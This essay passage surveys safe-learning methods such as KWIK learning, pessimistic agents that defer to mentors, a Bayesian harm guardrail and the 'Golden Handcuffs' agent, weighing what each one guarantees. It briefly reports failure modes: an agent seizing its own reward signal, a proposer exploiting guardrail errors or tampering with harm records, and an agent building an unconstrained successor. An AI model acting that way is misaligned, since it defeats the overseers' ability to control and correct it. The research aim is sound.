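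Even without noise, a learner that never guesses may have to ask many questions. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) describes a learner that always answers with the majority of its remaining hypotheses. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a learner with a million hypotheses makes at most 19 mistakes and never has to ask. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) recounts an algorithm between never guessing and always guessing. If allowed *k* mistakes, it asks at most (*k* + 1)*N*^(1/(*k* + 1)) questions, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. The table gives the limits for a million hypotheses.

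| Mistakes allowed | Most questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

Allowing a single mistake saves almost a million questions. That is an excellent bargain unless the mistake could be a catastrophe.

KWIK learning also forbids harmless mistakes. Suppose a future is acceptable only if it meets every condition on an unknown list drawn from 40 yes/no features. Li and colleagues note that a learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^20 questions, about a million. All the guessing learner's mistakes are refusals of acceptable futures, so it is just as safe. But it learns only if somebody tells it when it has wrongly refused, and most of its refusals may be correct.

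*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) points out that storage is also a problem, because a list of all the remaining hypotheses can take exponential memory. Taylor and colleagues add that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as short lists or weighted sums of a few features. A variant that works even when the true rule is not among the hypotheses may need exponentially many labels, even for weighted sums.

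### Planning for the worst plausible world

KWIK learning covers single answers, but an agent also has to consider the consequences of its actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent whose hypotheses are complete world models that predict observations and rewards. The agent ranks these models by posterior probability and keeps just enough of the top-ranked ones for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

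Suppose three models have posteriors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Under these models, a shortcut is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0, and a detour is worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The shortcut has the higher weighted average, 0.79 against 0.59. With β at 0.85, the agent keeps only the first two models and takes the shortcut. With β at 0.95, it also keeps the third, where the shortcut is worthless, and takes the detour.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything, so it can ask a mentor, either a person or a trusted program, to choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and estimates how well the mentor would do. The agent lets the mentor choose if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

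Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They give no rate, so this could take a very long time.

Their safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has not happened yet. Suppose the agent considers both the true world model and a copy of it in which every reward after *E* is zero. The two models make identical predictions until *E* happens, so the evidence before then cannot favour either. While the agent keeps the copy, any action that causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

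The agent drops the copy only if the copy's posterior falls to 1 − β or below. By a standard result about Bayesian learning, the chance that the true model's posterior ever falls to 1/*c* of its prior is at most 1/*c*. The copy's posterior stays proportional to the true model's, so if the copy's prior is *w*, the probability that the agent ever causes *E* before the mentor does is at most (1 − β)/*w*. For a copy with a prior of one in 100,000, keeping this bound at or below 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999.

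The copy resembles the "saferous" rule in that it matches the ordinary hypothesis until some condition changes. Most learners need a reason to dismiss such hypotheses, but this one keeps them and avoids the change. Its designers don't have to list the events they fear or even be able to recognise them. However, the method works only if the true environment is among the models and a program can detect *E* quickly enough for the copy to be among them too. The computation is also intractable except for very simple sets of models.

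The agent does more than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. This increases its reward, but it means an agent can avoid every action its mentor would never take and still combine permitted actions in proportions the mentor would not choose.

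### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to a guardrail that checks actions proposed by another system. Each hypothesis, or "theory", gives a probability that an action will cause harm. The probability under the true theory is unknown, but it can't exceed the highest probability of harm in a set of theories that includes the true one.

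If the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, the true theory's posterior approaches 1. After enough data, the guardrail can pick the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, and that theory's estimate of harm will be at least as high as the true risk. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

When the source of data changes, as it does when an agent learns, the guardrail keeps more theories. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set, so the highest risk estimate in the set is always at least the true risk.

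Suppose four theories start with equal priors and end up with posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. The risk of some action under each theory is 1%, 2%, 40% and 90%, respectively. The posterior-weighted average risk is 6.2%.

| α | Theories kept | Bound on the risk | Confidence guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 2% | about 60% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 40% | about 80% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 90% | about 96% |

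Higher confidence therefore comes from listening to less probable theories. With thousands of theories, at least one will probably object to almost any action.

Bengio and colleagues tested this with a simulated gambling machine that had ten arms and exploded if a payout was too high. They used 1,024 theories with equal priors, so a guarantee of 95% would require an α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, the guardrail performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than one that used the weighted average. The theorem is sound, but in this test the values of α small enough to give an informative guarantee made the guardrail too cautious to be useful.

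The method can help when labels are faulty. One theory may predict when harm happens and another when somebody records harm. Both fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, so more data won't favor the right one. A guardrail that keeps both theories can still refuse the first action that would tamper with the records, provided the right theory counts tampering as harm. But Bengio and colleagues warn that if a neural network estimates the probabilities, the system proposing actions might learn to find the network's mistakes.

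### Solomonoff induction

All these guarantees require the truth to be among the hypotheses. Solomonoff induction comes as close as possible to ensuring this by including every computer program that makes predictions, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of program length. The counting argument showed that some such preference has to come before any learning, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that this is also true of evolution. In their example, each creature in an infinite population is born with a function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Each day brings a new input, and only creatures that give the right output survive. If all functions are equally common at the start, three days of selection do not improve the survivors' odds, and only one in 19 of them survives the fourth day.

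Their case for short programs starts from a bound on the loss of a mixture of predictors. If the mixture gives predictor *i* a prior of *wᵢ*, the probability it assigns to any data is at least *wᵢ* times the probability that predictor *i* assigns. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds predictor *i*'s by at most log₂(1/*wᵢ*) bits. A 1,000-bit program with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ can therefore beat the mixture by at most 1,000 bits in total, however long the data continue.

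One objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving the learner access to all the information its designers already have, such as a copy of the web, and measuring length relative to that information. A program that outputs *Hamlet* is then short, because it can download the text, but a program that contains next year's sports results is long for anyone who doesn't already have them. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can do substantially better than this learner only if its code contains extra information about the data to be predicted, which no short program can create.

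This is a better reason for the prior than a general preference for simplicity, because it shows that no method people could obtain would do much better. It doesn't show that the predictions will be right. The learner is also impossible to compute, and several philosophers and computer scientists dispute that it is the ideal.

On safety, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest using the ideal learner as a baseline for understanding where real systems fall short in unfamiliar conditions. They also expect idealised agents built on it to reveal some risks in advance. Their guarantee is only limited reassurance, because it covers the total loss and not the loss on a particular case. Suppose the shortest program for "saferous" is 20 bits longer than the one for "safe". The learner then considers "safe" about a million times as probable. If "saferous" is correct, the learner loses about 20 bits once, which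 is a small loss for a forecaster. For a classifier of futures, that one case could be the catastrophe. If a false acceptance is more than about a million times as bad as a false refusal, million-to-one odds in favour of "safe" don't justify accepting.

### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) build that asymmetry into an agent. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a Solomonoff prior over environments and maximises expected reward. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −*L*, where *L* is very large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent could lose far more from a new scheme than it could gain.

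If *q* is the probability that every reward from now on will be −*L*, the expected value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*q*. A mentor takes over when the agent's estimate of its value drops to −1 or below, which must happen once *q* reaches 2/(*L* + 1). If *L* is about 2 million, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to make the mentor take over.

The agent also sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen mentor to learn from what mentors do. These periods take up a shrinking share of its time. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that on all but roughly *T*^(2/3) of the first *T* steps, the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor. The earlier pessimistic agent had only one mentor, and no such rate was proved for it.

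The safety guarantee depends on *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that detects an event *E*. If *L* is at least 2^(*K* + *C*), where *C* is a constant, the agent never causes *E* until a mentor has done so. This is because a short program for *E* also gives a short description of an environment in which *E* ruins everything, and the prior gives that environment enough weight to trigger the handover. If *L* is 1,000 times this minimum, mentors must cause *E* at least 36 times before the agent will.

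Each extra bit in the description of *E* doubles the required *L*. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an *L* above 10^30, even ignoring the constant, and a program that recognises serious harm in raw camera data would surely be much longer. The expected number of safety handovers also has an upper limit, but it is proportional to *L*. If the agent discounts rewards by 1% a step and the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit for the 100-bit event is more than 10^34 handovers. The actual number could be far lower, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a manageable one.

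Some events with short descriptions are unimportant. "The billionth step" is easy to describe, so a sufficiently large *L* makes the agent call its mentor at that step even if nothing else has changed. Such steps are rare because few numbers have short descriptions. The agent also avoids new events that are good. For example, it will not reach a superhuman level of performance if no mentor can reach that level and a short program can detect it.

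Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge these drawbacks and two further problems. Mentors have to remain safe in situations that other mentors or the agent have created. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Ebtekar and Cohen also describe earlier work by Cohen, Bengio and two co-authors (2025), whose agent maximises reward while staying close to a demonstrated human policy, so that it avoids actions the person would never take.

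### Would a capable reasoner simply ask?

In CoinRun, it seems the agent should have used the Bayesian method. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand side" fit the training levels equally well but conflict when the coin is moved. An agent that held both hypotheses could ask one question to find out which was correct.

*Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* develops this into an argument for optimism. A scientist has to notice when two theories fit the same evidence and look for an observation that would distinguish them. A system that can't do this will be bad at science, which limits how dangerous it can be. A system that can do it should apply the same skill to its goals. On this view, much of the work on extrapolating goals is ordinary work on making AI more capable.

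The argument covers only value learners, systems that act on their current best understanding of what people want while continuing to improve it. Its author predicts disaster for a capable system given a fixed, human-written goal, and does not consider systems that are dangerous only because they are superhuman at manipulation.

Those restrictions matter. AIXI is about as capable a reasoner as theory can describe, yet Ebtekar and Cohen cite arguments that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would seize control of its own reward signal. It could work out that its designers had meant something else, but its objective would give it no reason to act on that. The argument for holding back is convincing for a system that already treats people's intentions as the thing to learn. Training a system to do that is difficult because labels that fit two goals equally well also fit an agent that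 has one of them and doesn't investigate the other.

Testing goals also differs from testing theories in physics, where a physicist can see which prediction fails. An agent can try both goals in a level without rewards, but reaching the coin or the wall doesn't show which one people intended. The agent has to ask someone, and if one of the goals is dangerous, it has to ask before trying.

A Bayesian can accept these objections without giving up the framework. They concern what the learner treats as evidence and how it uses its posterior, and they don't show that probabilities are the wrong way to represent its uncertainty about goals.

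### When the right variables are missing

A more direct objection is that the learner may lack the concept it needs, as the vacuuming robot had no concept of a phone call. The Bayesian reply is to use a larger set of hypotheses. Solomonoff induction takes this to the limit by including every computable rule about the observations.

This works in principle for anything the observations reveal. If a microphone records the call, some program can detect it from the recording. If nothing records it, the learner can at best assign a probability that someone is on the phone and ask when that probability is too high. This is a sound use of Bayesian reasoning, but it requires labels showing that something unrecorded matters.

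Real learners can't use every program, and with a partial set they can be confident and wrong, like the robot that had no concept of lava. But enlarging the set makes a learner more hesitant. If it adds one "safe until this changes" rule for every condition that a program of up to 20 bits can detect, it could add up to about two million rules, each a potential reason to ask. A prior lets the learner ignore improbable rules, but then its safety depends on having given the right rule enough weight. Each design above has a setting (β, α or *L*) that controls this compromise, and none of the theorems determines the best value.

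### When the learner acquires a new concept

Bayes' rule moves probability among hypotheses the learner already has. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and one that nobody has formulated has no prior to update. The rule therefore doesn't cover what philosophers and economists call awareness growth, in which the learner thinks of a new hypothesis, as when doctors had to distinguish brain death from a stopped heart.

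The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the old hypotheses keep their relative probabilities when a new one is added. Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the learner adds a fourth with probability 0.2. The first three then shrink to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, still in the ratio 6:3:1. The rule doesn't determine whether the new hypothesis should get 0.2 or 0.02, though this number may determine whether the learner asks for help.

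Critics, including the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, object that even the old ratios should sometimes change. For example, the vacuuming robot might at first give equal weight to "by day" and "everyone awake". If it then learns the concept of a night shift, it should favour the second rule even without a new label, because daytime seemed relevant only as a sign that people were awake.

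One Bayesian response is to reserve some probability in advance for "something I haven't thought of". This makes the learner less confident, but ordinary updating requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, which can't be calculated for an unspecified one. The Golden Handcuffs design partly avoids this problem by assigning the worst reward to environments in which a new event makes past experience irrelevant, so it doesn't need to predict what an unknown possibility would look like.

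A more ambitious reply is that an ideal learner never becomes aware of anything new, since Solomonoff induction starts with every computable hypothesis. On this view, a seemingly new concept is a program that a limited learner has only just found. That may be correct, but any system we could build would be limited and would still have to discover hypotheses as it learned. Ebtekar and colleagues themselves say that a learner with limited resources can't commit to a universal prior at the start and has to accumulate its inductive bias over time. They expect practical methods to combine Bayesian updating with proposing and testing new hypotheses. For a safe classifier, the important decision is then what to do before it has found the right hypothesis.

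### When there may be no right answer

Uncertainty about a label normally presupposes that a correct label exists. But people's values developed in a narrow range of circumstances, and they may not determine any verdict about some very strange worlds. For example, two ways of extending the concept of liberty that agree on every historical case might disagree about a society of copied minds, with nothing in anyone's values to decide between them. A posterior of 60% for one of them would then not be the probability of anything being true.

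The KWIK algorithm assumes there is a true rule with an answer for every case. If one person accepts a future and another rejects it, the two labels together eliminate every hypothesis. The learner would correctly conclude that its hypothesis set didn't contain the true rule, and might look for a missing feature that doesn't exist.

A Bayesian learner could instead ask about something that has an answer, such as the share of people who would accept the future. According to Li and colleagues, estimating a probability to within ε, with a chance δ of failure, takes (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) noisy answers. For an error of at most 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, that is 185 answers. The learner might then find that about 60% of people would accept the future. Whether 60% is enough is a separate decision that more answers of the same kind would not settle.

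Another reply is to define the right label as the verdict some group would reach after long reflection. This gives the hypotheses a definite subject, but somebody has to choose the group and the procedure. Different choices could lead to different verdicts, so the uncertainty is now about the procedure instead of the future.

Perhaps the best Bayesian reply is to add a third label, "undetermined". Hypotheses can then differ about which futures people's values cover, and the proof for the KWIK algorithm still works with three labels. When all the remaining hypotheses agree on "undetermined", the learner passes the case to people and tells them that they have to decide it, since there is no answer to discover.

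How far the learner should extend a person's answer depends on whether the person is reporting a value they already have or settling a question their values had left open. A reported value is evidence about similar futures. But someone who settles an open question may settle the next one differently, so a learner that treats the first decision as evidence may extend it further than they intended. The distinction also affects how long the learner will need people. The pessimistic agents ask their mentors less and less because they are learning a fixed environment. If each new kind of world requires a new decision about what to value, the learner may never be able to ask less often.
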